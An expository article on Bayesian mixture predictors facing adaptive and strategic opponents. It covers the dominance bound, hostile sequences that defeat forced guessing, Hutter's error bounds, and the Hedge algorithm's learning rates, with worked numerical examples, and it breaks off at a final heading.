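# Bayesian mixture predictors against adaptive and strategic opponents

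## What is a Bayesian mixture predictor, and what counts as beating it?

A Bayesian mixture predictor forecasts a sequence one step at a time. It gives a weight to each hypothesis in a collection of hypotheses about how the sequence arises, and its forecast is the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that outcome a higher probability. Laplace's estimate of the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow is an early example. The method is now standard in statistics, data compression and machine learning, and philosophers use it to study induction.

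Much of the theory assumes that the process generating the data does not depend on the forecaster. The problem is harder when someone, such as an adversary or a rival in a game, chooses the data with the forecaster in mind. Whether a mixture can be beaten then depends on what it contains, how it is scored, and what "beaten" means.

### The prediction game

Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) describes forecasting as a game against Nature, his name for whatever produces the data. In each round, the forecaster looks at the outcomes so far and states a probability for each possible next outcome. Nature then reveals the outcome, and the forecaster incurs a loss that depends on how far off the forecast was. A forecaster is therefore a rule that assigns a forecast to every finite string of past outcomes. For example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next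 toss after k heads in n tosses.

To build a mixture, take hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every finite sequence. Give them positive weights w₁, w₂, and so on that sum to one. These weights are the prior, and the hypotheses that carry weight form the class. The mixture, usually written ξ, gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

The mixture's forecast for a next outcome a, given past outcomes x, is the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, writes this ratio as a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, in which hypothesis i now has weight wᵢμᵢ(x)/ξ(x). Bayes' rule gives the same weights round by round. It multiplies each old weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest outcome, then divides the results by their sum so that the new weights sum to one.

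Suppose the class holds two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it lands heads with probability 0.8. Each starts with weight 0.5, so the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The coin lands heads. Each weight is multiplied by the probability its hypothesis gave to heads, which yields 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the biased one. Dividing both by their sum, 0.65, gives the second row of the table. The second toss lands tails, to which the biased hypothesis gave a probability of only 0.2, so the fair hypothesis now has the larger weight.

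| | Weight of "fair" | Weight of "biased" | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| After heads | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.685 |
| After heads, then tails | 0.610 | 0.390 | 0.617 |

### The universal mixture

The universal mixture, which Ray Solomonoff in effect proposed in 1964, includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines its standard prior by giving the i-th hypothesis in a fixed list the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

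No program can compute this mixture exactly. Listing only the computable hypotheses would require testing whether a given program will output all its probabilities or get stuck, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide such questions in general (the halting problem). The usual definition therefore uses a larger class that a program can list, which contains every assignment of probability whose values a program can approach from below with estimates that never decrease. For some of these, the probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a rescaling that corrects this in the mixture without harming its predictions.

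With the larger class, an algorithm can approximate the mixture's probability for a whole sequence from below, but at no stage can we tell how far the approximation still is from the true value. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both increase. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), there is an algorithm that converges to the correct forecast in the limit, but it isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that the halting problem also rules out any good computable approximation. Theorems about the universal mixture therefore concern an ideal, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

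Researchers also disagree about how universal the class is. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg objects that computability limits what people and machines can calculate, and that there is little reason to think it also limits what the world can do. The objection seems right within its scope, and it matters more when the data come from an opponent who knows something that no program in the class contains.

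### Losses, regret and what the class is for

The two most important ways to score a predictor are log loss and 0–1 loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit whatever happens, a confident correct forecast has a loss near zero, and the loss is infinite if the predictor gave the outcome that occurred probability zero. Under 0–1 loss, the predictor must name an outcome, and its loss is one if the guess is wrong and zero if it is right.

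Log loss suits mixtures because logarithms turn products into sums, so a forecaster's total loss over many rounds is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. In the coin example, the mixture gave "heads, tails" a probability of 0.65 × 0.315 = 0.205, which is the average of 0.25 from the fair hypothesis and 0.16 from the biased one. Its total log loss is therefore 2.29 bits, against 2 bits for the fair hypothesis and 2.64 for the biased one. Merhav and Feder (1998) point out in their survey *Universal Prediction* that this total is also the length, in bits, to which an ideal compression scheme built on those forecasts would shrink the data.

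The 0–1 loss is much cruder than log loss. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.51 and one who gives it 0.49 have nearly the same log loss, but they predict opposite outcomes, so one has a 0–1 loss of 1 and the other has 0. *does solomonoff always win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses this contrast to distinguish games with a logarithmic score, which test only the forecasts, from games that require a move, which also test the rule for turning forecasts into moves.

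Raw loss is a poor measure of skill because some data are hard to predict. The usual measure is regret, the predictor's total loss minus that of the best member of a comparison class on the same sequence. After the two tosses above, the mixture's regret against its own two hypotheses is 0.29 bits. In the long run, the growth rate of regret is what matters. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which means the predictor stays worse than the best member by a fixed amount per round. If regret grows more slowly than that, it is sublinear, and the gap per round shrinks toward zero. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) reviews results showing that, for a class with k smoothly varying parameters, the lowest expected regret that can be guaranteed over N rounds is roughly (k/2) log N. For a coin of unknown bias (k = 1), this leading term is about five bits over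 1,000 tosses.

One can average regret over the data that a hypothesis would generate or measure it on the worst sequence, and the choice affects which predictor is best. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) sets out both criteria. A mixture with a suitable prior minimizes average regret under the least favourable hypothesis, provided that such a prior exists. The predictor that minimizes regret on the worst sequence is instead normalized maximum likelihood, which gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any member of the class gives it.

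In the realizable case, the class contains the process that generates the data, and the hypotheses are candidates for the truth. If the class is countable and the true hypothesis has positive weight, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls this theorem Bayesian consistency. In the non-realizable case, the process lies outside the class, and the hypotheses are better thought of as rival forecasters. The goal is then only to predict about as well as the best of them.

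Most real applications are non-realizable. Laplace treated sunrises as independent tosses of one coin, though Ryabko remarks that they plainly are not. Models of this kind are still among the most used. A class can be useful even if all its hypotheses are false. Sterkenburg gives the example of data in which each outcome depends on the one before. No coin hypothesis is true of such data, but the coin with the right long-run frequency may still forecast tolerably well.

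### Who chooses the data

The simplest opponent is a sequence of outcomes fixed before play begins, so the predictor's moves cannot affect it. An adaptive opponent chooses each move based on all earlier moves, including the predictor's. A strategic opponent is an adaptive opponent that has its own payoff and chooses moves to increase it.

Hostility and adaptiveness are separate matters. If a forecaster follows a known deterministic rule, an enemy with enough computing power can work out all the forecasts in advance and write down a fixed sequence that contradicts each of them. Adaptiveness matters when different forecasts or moves would have changed what came next, because a rival predictor's loss on the recorded sequence then no longer shows how that rival would have done. A strategic opponent need not be hostile either. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both gain if each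 can tell which side the other will take.

### Every forecaster is Bayesian for some prior

Almost any forecaster is Bayesian for some prior, so asking whether Bayesian forecasters as such can be beaten is an empty question.

Multiplying the forecasts of Laplace's rule along each possible pair of tosses gives the probability of that pair. Two heads get 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two tails. Heads then tails gets 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as does tails then heads. These four probabilities sum to one, so they can serve as a prior over four hypotheses, each of which fixes the outcome of both tosses. If the first toss is a head, Bayes' rule eliminates the two hypotheses that start with tails. The remaining two had prior weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so "two heads" now has probability 2/3. The forecast for another head is therefore 2/3, the same as under Laplace's rule.

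This calculation didn't depend on whether the rule was a good one. A forecaster who always gives probability 2/3 to the side that has come up less often also has a prior, one that favours sequences in which the numbers of heads and tails stay close. In general, a rule for predicting the next outcome determines a probability for every sequence, and the rule can be recovered from those probabilities. Sterkenburg describes this as the equivalence of conditional and joint distributions, and Ryabko concludes from it that predictors and data sources are mathematically the same kind of object. The equivalence fails only where probabilities are zero. For example, the "straight rule" forecasts with the observed frequency, so after one head it gives probability one to another. If tails follows, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, but the straight rule still gives a forecast of one half.

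When one forecaster outpredicts another, both are normally Bayesian, so asking whether a Bayesian mixture can be beaten becomes meaningful once its class and weights are fixed before the data arrive. For instance, a mixture over coins of every possible bias ignores the order of outcomes. De Finetti proved the converse: any forecaster whose probabilities for an infinite sequence of binary outcomes never depend on their order is a mixture over coins.

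The comparison class needs limits for a similar reason. Merhav and Feder observe that every sequence has a perfect predictor, the one that outputs exactly that sequence, and that every deterministic predictor does as badly as possible on some sequence. Ryabko adds that without restrictions on the data or the rivals, no predictor can guarantee better performance than one that predicts fifty-fifty in every round.

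### Three meanings of "beating"

Beating a mixture may mean doing better than it on the same sequence. If the data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, Laplace's rule, which is a mixture over coins, predicts close to one half and loses about one bit per round. A forecaster outside the class that expects alternation soon loses almost nothing per round. Rivals inside the class have a much smaller advantage. On an unbroken run of n heads, the coin that always lands heads beats Laplace's rule by log(n + 1) in total, which is only about ten bits after 1,000 tosses. This gap keeps growing with n because Laplace's rule spreads its prior over a continuum of biases, so no single coin has positive weight. When a rival does have positive weight, a mixture's shortfall against it under log loss never exceeds a fixed amount that depends on that weight.

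Making a predictor err is different from beating it, which requires some attainable alternative to have lower loss. If a source tosses a fair coin, every guesser is wrong half the time on average, and every forecaster's expected log loss is at least one bit per round, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the source works. No other predictor could be expected to do better, so high loss alone is not evidence of a fault in the predictor.

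In a game, an opponent can also beat the predictor by earning more. Suppose two drivers head straight for each other in each round. If both drive on, they crash and each loses 10. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, and if both swerve, neither gains anything. One driver never swerves, and the other predicts the first driver's moves with a mixture whose class includes "always drives on". Within a few rounds the forecasts are almost perfect, with a log loss per round close to zero. Swerving is the best reply to an opponent who is certain to drive on, so the forecaster swerves and loses 1 in every round, while the opponent gains 1.

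## Can a hostile sequence beat a mixture?

In a hostile sequence, each outcome is the opposite of what a given predictor considers more likely. Whether such a sequence can beat a Bayesian mixture depends on what the players have to do in each round, as three games with binary outcomes show.

- **Log score.** Each player states a probability for the next outcome and incurs log loss.
- **Betting.** Each player starts with the same sum of money and may stake any part of it on 0 or 1 at even odds. Nobody can go into debt.
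- **Guessing.** Each player must call 0 or 1, and wins a dollar if the call is right and loses a dollar if it is wrong. Debts are allowed.

Under log score and in betting, no sequence can put a mixture far behind any hypothesis with a reasonable prior weight, but in guessing, a hostile sequence makes the mixture lose every round.

### The dominance bound

The guarantee for log loss follows almost directly from the definition of a mixture. The probability ξ(x) that the mixture gives to a sequence x is a sum of terms wᵢμᵢ(x), none of which is negative. Dropping all the terms but one can only lower the sum, so for every hypothesis i and every sequence x,

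ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

This property is dominance, and Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives nearly all his results about mixtures from it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log₂ μᵢ(x) is hypothesis i's. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds hypothesis i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, however long the game lasts. This bound is one bit for a hypothesis with prior weight 1/2, and just under ten bits for one with prior weight 1/1,000.

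Bayes' rule explains why the gap stops growing. Updating on the outcomes x multiplies the weight of hypothesis i by μᵢ(x)/ξ(x), and the logarithm of that factor is the mixture's excess loss over the hypothesis. For example, if a hypothesis started with weight 1/8 and now has weight 1/2, its weight has grown fourfold and the mixture has lost two bits more than the hypothesis. An opponent can widen the gap only with outcomes that raise the hypothesis's weight, and no weight can exceed one. Once the hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the mixture makes nearly the same forecasts.

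The derivation does not depend on where x came from. An adaptive opponent may know the prior, compute the mixture's next forecast and then pick the outcome that gives the mixture the largest loss. After n rounds, the result is one of the 2ⁿ possible strings of outcomes, and the inequality holds for all of them. If the opponent chooses its moves at random, the inequality holds for every string it might produce. However, the bound compares losses only on the string that the opponent actually produced.

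The hypothesis doesn't have to be true either. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the universal mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis. The mixture's log loss therefore exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most K bits plus a constant, even on a sequence that no program can produce. This partly answers Sterkenburg's objection that the world may not be computable, because the bound only requires the rival forecaster to be computable. The bound doesn't cover a rival with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

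### The same bound in money

A player can turn a forecast into a bet. A player who gives 1 a probability p above one half stakes the fraction 2p − 1 of the bankroll on 1. The bankroll is then multiplied by 2p if 1 comes up and by 2(1 − p) if 0 does. A player who thinks 0 more likely does the same with the outcomes swapped. Either way, the factor is twice the probability that the player gave to the actual outcome. A player who starts with one dollar and bets according to the mixture ξ therefore has 2ⁿξ(x) dollars after n rounds. Conversely, every betting strategy that never risks debt corresponds to some forecast.

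Dominance now means that the mixture always has at least wᵢ times as much money as a player who bets according to hypothesis i. The mixture's bankroll is the same as that of an investor who divides a starting sum among several managers in proportion to the prior weights. Each manager bets only his own share, following one hypothesis, so manager i always holds wᵢ times what the player has. No share can fall below zero, so the investor's total is at least as large as manager i's share.

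If the class contains a fair coin, one of the managers never bets. The mixture always keeps at least that manager's share, so no sequence can ruin it. By the same bound, if some hypothesis with positive weight would make money without limit on a sequence, the mixture does too, though its capital may be smaller by a constant factor.

### Being wrong in every round

No such bound holds in the guessing game. For any deterministic rule that guesses the next outcome from the past ones, an opponent can make each outcome the opposite of the rule's guess, so that the rule is wrong in every round. An opponent who knows the rule can work out its guesses in advance and write out the whole sequence before play begins.

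The rule can be compared with two simple players, one who always calls 0 and one who always calls 1. Exactly one of them is right in each round, so after n rounds at least one has been right at least n/2 times. The rule has been wrong every round, so its regret against the better constant guess is at least n/2 mistakes, which is linear in n. In dollars, the rule is down n, while the two simple players' balances add up to zero, so at least one of them is not in debt. The better constant guess may change during the game, and nobody needs to know in advance which one it will be.

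### One sequence, three results

Consider a mixture that puts weight 1/2 on a fair coin and 1/2 on Laplace's rule. In the guessing game, the player calls whichever outcome is more likely under the mixture, and calls 1 in a tie. The hostile sequence for this player is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

In round 1 both hypotheses give each outcome a probability of one half. The player calls 1, and the outcome is 0. Laplace's rule now gives 1 a probability of only 1/3, so the mixture gives it (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.417. The player calls 0, and the outcome is 1. There is now one outcome of each kind, so both hypotheses return to one half, the player calls 1 again, and the same two mistakes repeat forever.

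| Round | Forecast for 1 | Guess | Outcome | Bankroll after the round | Excess log loss over the fair coin (bits) | Wrong guesses so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0 | 1 | 0.767 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.4994 | 0 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.83 | 100 |

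The fair coin gives the whole 100-round string a probability of 2^(−100). Laplace's rule gives it 0.124 times as much, because it spreads its prior over all biases and so puts more probability on lopsided counts and less on fifty–fifty. The mixture's probability is the average of the two, or 0.562 times that of the fair coin. The player who bets therefore keeps about 56% of the starting bankroll, and the player scored by log loss has lost about 100.83 bits, compared with 100 for the fair coin. The player who guesses has been wrong 100 times and is $100 down, while both constant players have broken even.

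After 10,000 rounds, the mixture has guessed wrong every time, but its loss is only 0.98 bits more than the fair coin's, and it still has 50.6% of its bankroll. Dominance guarantees that this excess never passes one bit and that the bankroll never falls below half its starting value.

### Why tiny deviations do so much damage

A call flips when the forecast crosses one half, however small the change in the forecast. In round 100 of the example, both players slightly favor 0. The betting player stakes about 0.11% of the bankroll on it, but the guessing player must risk a full dollar.

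Dominance also limits how far the mixture's predictions can deviate from 1/2. On a hostile sequence, the mixture gives each actual outcome a probability of 1/2 − ε, where ε may vary from round to round. Its log loss in each round exceeds a fair coin's by −log₂(1 − 2ε) bits, which is at least 2ε/ln 2. If the fair coin has weight w in the mixture, the total excess can't be more than log₂(1/w) bits, so the deviations add up to at most ½ ln(1/w), even over infinitely many rounds. For w = 1/2 the limit is about 0.35.

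A mixture that contains the fair coin thus responds sensibly to a hostile sequence, because its forecasts approach one half, which expresses uncertainty about the next outcome. But the guessing game requires a definite guess, and whenever the forecast differs from one half, the sequence continues with the outcome the mixture considered less likely.

The mixture misses the pattern 0101... only because no hypothesis in its class predicts alternation. Suppose we give 1% of the prior to a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to 0101... and split the rest equally between the fair coin and Laplace's rule. Against the same sequence, the new mixture is wrong only in round 2.

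However, the enlarged mixture also has a hostile sequence. It now gives 0 a slightly higher probability than 1 in round 1, so the opponent plays 1. This rules out the alternating hypothesis and leaves only the two original ones, which the opponent already knows how to defeat. The new hostile sequence is 1, 0, followed by 01 repeated forever. Adding this sequence to the class would again produce a deterministic guesser with a hostile sequence.

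This argument applies to very large classes too. If a program can compute a mixture's guesses, a slightly longer program can run it and reverse each guess. Every such mixture therefore has a computable hostile sequence, and no hypothesis in its class predicts that sequence with certainty. The universal mixture has a hypothesis for every computable sequence, so its hostile sequence exists, but no program can compute it.

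### When the source is in the class

In the realizable case, forced guesses are much less dangerous. Suppose first that a hypothesis of weight w predicts the actual sequence with certainty. Its log loss is zero, so the mixture's total log loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits. Whenever the mixture guesses wrong, it gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half and lost at least one bit, so it can make at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses in total. With 1% of the prior on the alternating pattern, the limit is six wrong guesses, and the mixture above made one.

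Hutter shows that the limit on mistakes can't be lowered in general. His example is a class of 2ⁿ equally weighted sequences, one for each possible beginning of length n. Every deterministic predictor gets all n guesses wrong on one of these beginnings. Each sequence has weight 2^(−n), so the limit is also n mistakes. A hostile sequence can therefore belong to the class, but only if its prior weight is small enough to allow that many mistakes.

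Random sources are harder to analyse, because even a player who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the universal mixture's forecasts approach those of any computable source, in that the expected squared differences have a finite sum. Hutter points out that this theorem doesn't exclude a case where the informed player's chance of error in round n shrinks like 1/n², which gives finitely many errors in total, while the mixture's shrinks like 1/n, which gives infinitely many.

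Hutter's own bound does. Let E be the expected number of errors of an informed player, who knows the source and always calls the more likely outcome. Let D = ln(1/w), where w is the source's weight in the mixture. The mixture's expected number of errors exceeds E by at most

D + √(4ED + D²).

Suppose the source has weight 1/1,024, so that D is about 6.9, and the informed player is wrong in a third of rounds. The bound then allows the mixture about 103 extra errors in 1,000 rounds (about 10% of rounds) and about 3,050 in a million (about 0.3%).

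Much of the remaining difficulty comes from sources whose probabilities are close to one half. Hutter shows that if the true probabilities always stay at least ε from one half, the expected number of extra errors never exceeds D/ε². This is because the mixture guesses differently from the informed player only when its forecast is off by at least ε, and dominance limits how often that can happen. If the probabilities are always 1/3 or 2/3, the bound for the same mixture is about 250 extra errors, however many rounds are played.

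Hutter illustrates the bounds with a dealer who has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed. The dealer picks a die for each throw by a fixed rule, for example from the digits of π. A player pays $3 per round and gets back $5 for a correct call. A player who knows the rule is right two thirds of the time and earns 33 cents per round on average. A player who always calls the colour to which the universal mixture assigns the higher probability is sure of an expected profit after about 229 rounds for each bit in the shortest program for the dealer's rule, or about 2,300 rounds for a ten-bit rule.

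A player who knows the rule but calls each colour with its true probability does worse, winning only five ninths of the time and losing 22 cents per round. Always choosing the more likely outcome is therefore the best policy against a source that the player understands, although it is also the policy that the hostile sequence exploits. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) concludes that the universal mixture can make money in every "passive" game of chance for which a winning strategy exists. A game is passive if the player's bets don't affect the outcomes, and the theorem also requires the source to be computable.

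These bounds concern averages over everything the source might produce. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, instead ask how badly a single run can go. Over n rounds, they show, the number of extra errors per round stays below

2√(D/(nδ)) + √(8 ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a source of weight 1/1,024 and a million rounds, this guarantees with 99% probability that the mixture makes fewer than about 59,000 extra errors. That is a much weaker guarantee than the average of 3,050 or less in the earlier example.

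Part of the difference is unavoidable. Frey and colleagues construct a source and a predictor that forecasts well on average and makes no extra errors in most runs. In a rare run, however, the predictor is wrong in almost every round while an informed player is right. A general bound therefore can't make the term with δ grow much more slowly as δ shrinks. Their results assume that nature draws the entire sequence before the first prediction, so they don't apply to an opponent who reacts. The dominance bound doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only log loss and betting.

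### Are hostile environments rare?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, has argued that the hostile sequence is too exceptional to count against the universal mixture. In ordinary situations, he says, a proof that a predictor makes good forecasts should generally carry over to its decisions. In his view, anyone who denies this is assuming that the environment is an adversary strictly more intelligent than the predictor. He thinks the same kind of assumption leads people to adopt randomized algorithms.

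Dominance makes his point precise for sources in the class. A mixture gives each outcome of its hostile sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n outcomes a joint probability of at most 2^(−n). By dominance, a source of weight w can give them at most 2^(−n)/w. A source with weight 1/1,024 therefore has less than one chance in 10²⁷ of producing the hostile string of length 100. We can safely ignore the hostile sequence if the data come from a source with reasonable prior weight.

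The dispute is about sources outside the class, and counting sequences does not settle it. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ binary strings of length 100, exactly one contradicts every guess of a given deterministic player, and exactly one agrees with every guess. Hostile strings are therefore rare if all strings are equally likely. But under that assumption past bits give no information about the next one, so every player is right 50 times on average, and the universal mixture guesses no better than a player who always calls 0.

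Defending learning on the grounds that hostile environments are rare requires a prior that favours orderly sequences and also covers uncomputable ones. The universal mixture's prior is unsuitable because none of its hypotheses is certain of an uncomputable sequence, and because whether to trust that prior is the question at issue. Nobody in the debate could name a suitable prior over all of mathematics, and the hostile construction suggests why one is hard to find. Any exactly defined prior determines its mixture's guesses, so "the sequence that contradicts all those guesses" is a short description of a sequence to which the prior gives no positive weight.

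This resembles Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that no short phrase can name" is itself a short phrase that seems to name that number. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, raised a version of it as a problem for universal priors, though he admitted that he didn't really understand what it shows. The paradox gives some reason to doubt that a prior over everything is possible, but it doesn't show that our world contains hostile sequences.

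Defenders also argue that, although the mixture loses, every deterministic guesser has a hostile sequence too. The construction is then no reason to replace the mixture with another deterministic rule, whereas the dominance bound is an advantage over rivals that lack it. Critics reply that one can invent games to favour almost any method, and that nobody has shown log score to be more typical of real problems than forced guessing. People often have to choose between two acts and cannot make a partial bet. The defence seems sound, but it covers only deterministic rivals. A player who tosses a fair coin for each guess expects to be right half the time on any sequence fixed in advance, including the one on which the mixture is always wrong.

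## Does randomizing, or learning more slowly, protect a mixture?

A player who guesses by coin toss is safe from a hostile sequence but never learns, so about half the guesses will be wrong even if every outcome is a 1. The Hedge algorithm, also known as exponential weights, combines the coin's protection with learning. In each round, it picks a hypothesis at random and makes that hypothesis's guess. Over time, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that have made the fewest mistakes. Hedge has a good guarantee on every sequence, but only if the probabilities shift slowly enough.

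### How Hedge works

Suppose N experts each recommend a guess every round. Each expert could be a hypothesis in a mixture, recommending the outcome more likely under that hypothesis. Hedge starts by giving each expert a weight of 1/N, then repeats four steps.

1. Pick an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and make its guess.
2. Observe every expert's 0–1 loss.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate.
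4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.

Step 3 cuts a mistaken expert's weight to 37% of its previous value when η = 1, and to 90% when η = 0.1. As η grows without limit, Hedge becomes Follow-the-Leader, which always follows the expert with the fewest mistakes so far.

The player's expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses. To bound its total over T rounds, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, compare it with a second quantity, the mix loss:

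m = −(1/η) ln Σₖ wₖ e^(−ηℓₖ),

where wₖ is expert k's weight and ℓₖ its loss in that round. The sum inside the logarithm is the fraction of the total weight that survives step 3. Multiplying these fractions over all T rounds gives the weight that would be left if the player had never rescaled, which is (1/N) Σₖ e^(−ηLₖ), where Lₖ is expert k's total loss. This is at least as large as the best expert's term alone, (1/N) e^(−ηL\*). Taking logarithms, the total mix loss is at most L\* + (ln N)/η. The argument is the one behind dominance, with e^(−ηLₖ) in place of a probability.

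The expected loss is larger than the mix loss, but an inequality due to Hoeffding limits the difference to η/8 per round when losses lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two parts gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the weights take longer to move to a good expert, while the second term grows with η. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret bound of √((T ln N)/2), sublinear in T.

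### Two experts who are wrong in turn

If one expert is wrong in every odd-numbered round and the other in every even-numbered round, each makes 500 mistakes over 1,000 rounds.

Hedge with η = 1 starts with equal weights, so its expected loss in round 1 is 0.5. The first expert is wrong in that round, which lowers its weight to 0.27 and raises the second expert's to 0.73. The second expert is wrong in round 2, so the expected loss is 0.73. The weights are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. The player's expected loss is 1.23 per pair of rounds, or about 616 in total, compared with 500 for either expert. Regret grows linearly even though the player randomizes every guess.

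The tuned learning rate for two experts and 1,000 rounds is about 0.074, which guarantees an excess below 19 on every sequence. On this sequence the excess is only about 9, because one mistake barely moves the weights from 50–50.

Slow learning increases losses on easy data. The table shows expected losses over 1,000 rounds in the alternating case and in a case where one expert is always right and the other always wrong. When the experts are tied, a player chooses between them by flipping a fair coin.

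| Player | Experts wrong in turn | One expert always right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader | 750 | 0.5 |
| Hedge, η = 1 | 616 | 1.0 |
| Hedge, η = 0.074 | 509 | 9.6 |
| Best expert | 500 | 0 |

De Rooij and colleagues designed FlipFlop to get the benefits of both approaches. It alternates between Follow-the-Leader and a version of Hedge that lowers its learning rate as the gap between expected loss and mix loss accumulates. Its regret stays within a constant factor of the smaller of Follow-the-Leader's regret and the regret bound for that version of Hedge. Unlike the tuning formula above, it doesn't require T in advance. A simpler way to handle an unknown T is to guess a value and restart with double the guess whenever the game outlasts it.

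No algorithm can improve much on √T regret in the worst case. Suppose a fair coin decides every outcome, and one expert always calls 0 while the other always calls 1. Every player expects 500 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. But the coin rarely splits evenly, so the luckier expert makes only about 487 mistakes on average. Every player therefore has an expected regret of about 12.6, not far below Hedge's guarantee of 18.6. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) notes that the √T rate is the best possible in general for bounded losses.

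### What the opponent may see

Hedge's guarantee assumes that the opponent chooses the outcome before seeing which expert the player has drawn. The opponent may know the algorithm, the learning rate and the current weights, and may have watched every earlier guess. If it also saw the draw, it could make every guess wrong at any learning rate.

Slow learning doesn't protect a player who never randomizes. Always following the expert with the larger weight is a deterministic rule, so at any learning rate an opponent can choose a sequence that makes it wrong every time. Randomizing, in turn, protects a player only if the player also learns slowly.

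Hedge's bound applies to expected loss, so the actual number of mistakes also depends on chance. Over 1,000 rounds, that number has a standard deviation of at most about 16, which is also of order √T. Like the dominance bound, Hedge's bound compares losses only on the outcomes that occurred.

### Why Bayes' rule is safe under log loss

When the experts state probabilities and incur log loss in natural logarithms, step 3 with η = 1 multiplies the weight of an expert that gave the outcome probability p by e^(ln p) = p, as Bayes' rule does. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore presents exponential weights as generalizing the Bayesian mixture from log loss to other losses.

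The same learning rate that led to 116 extra mistakes in the alternating example is harmless here. Vladimir Vovk, who developed a general version of the algorithm around 1990, explained the difference with the idea of a mixable loss. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any experts and any weights, the player can find a single prediction whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome. The player's total loss is then no greater than the total mix loss, and the regret is at most (ln N)/η, which has no term that grows with T.

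Log loss is mixable at rate one because its mix loss, −ln Σₖ wₖpₖ, is the log loss of the averaged forecast. The Bayesian mixture is therefore the prediction that Vovk's definition requires. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) states the general result that Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm reduces to a Bayesian mixture under log loss. With equal prior weights, the dominance bound limits the regret to at most ln N.

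The 0–1 loss isn't mixable at any learning rate η > 0. Suppose two experts of equal weight disagree. At η = 1, the mix loss is −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2) ≈ 0.38 whichever expert is right. A player who names an outcome loses 1 if the other occurs. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.5 on either outcome, and biasing the coin raises the expected loss on one of them. No strategy can therefore keep the expected loss to 0.38 on both outcomes. A smaller η brings the mix loss closer to 0.5, but it stays below 0.5 for every η > 0.

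This gap accounts for all of the player's excess loss in the alternating example. At η = 1, the mix loss over each pair of rounds totals exactly 1, the same as each expert's loss. The player's expected loss exceeds the mix loss by 0.12 in the first round of each pair and 0.11 in the second, for an excess of about 116 over 500 pairs.

A forecaster scored by log loss therefore has no reason to learn more slowly than Bayes' rule, even against an opponent. A lower learning rate can make sense when the player must act on the weights and those actions are scored by a loss that is not mixable.

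### A wrong model can do the same damage

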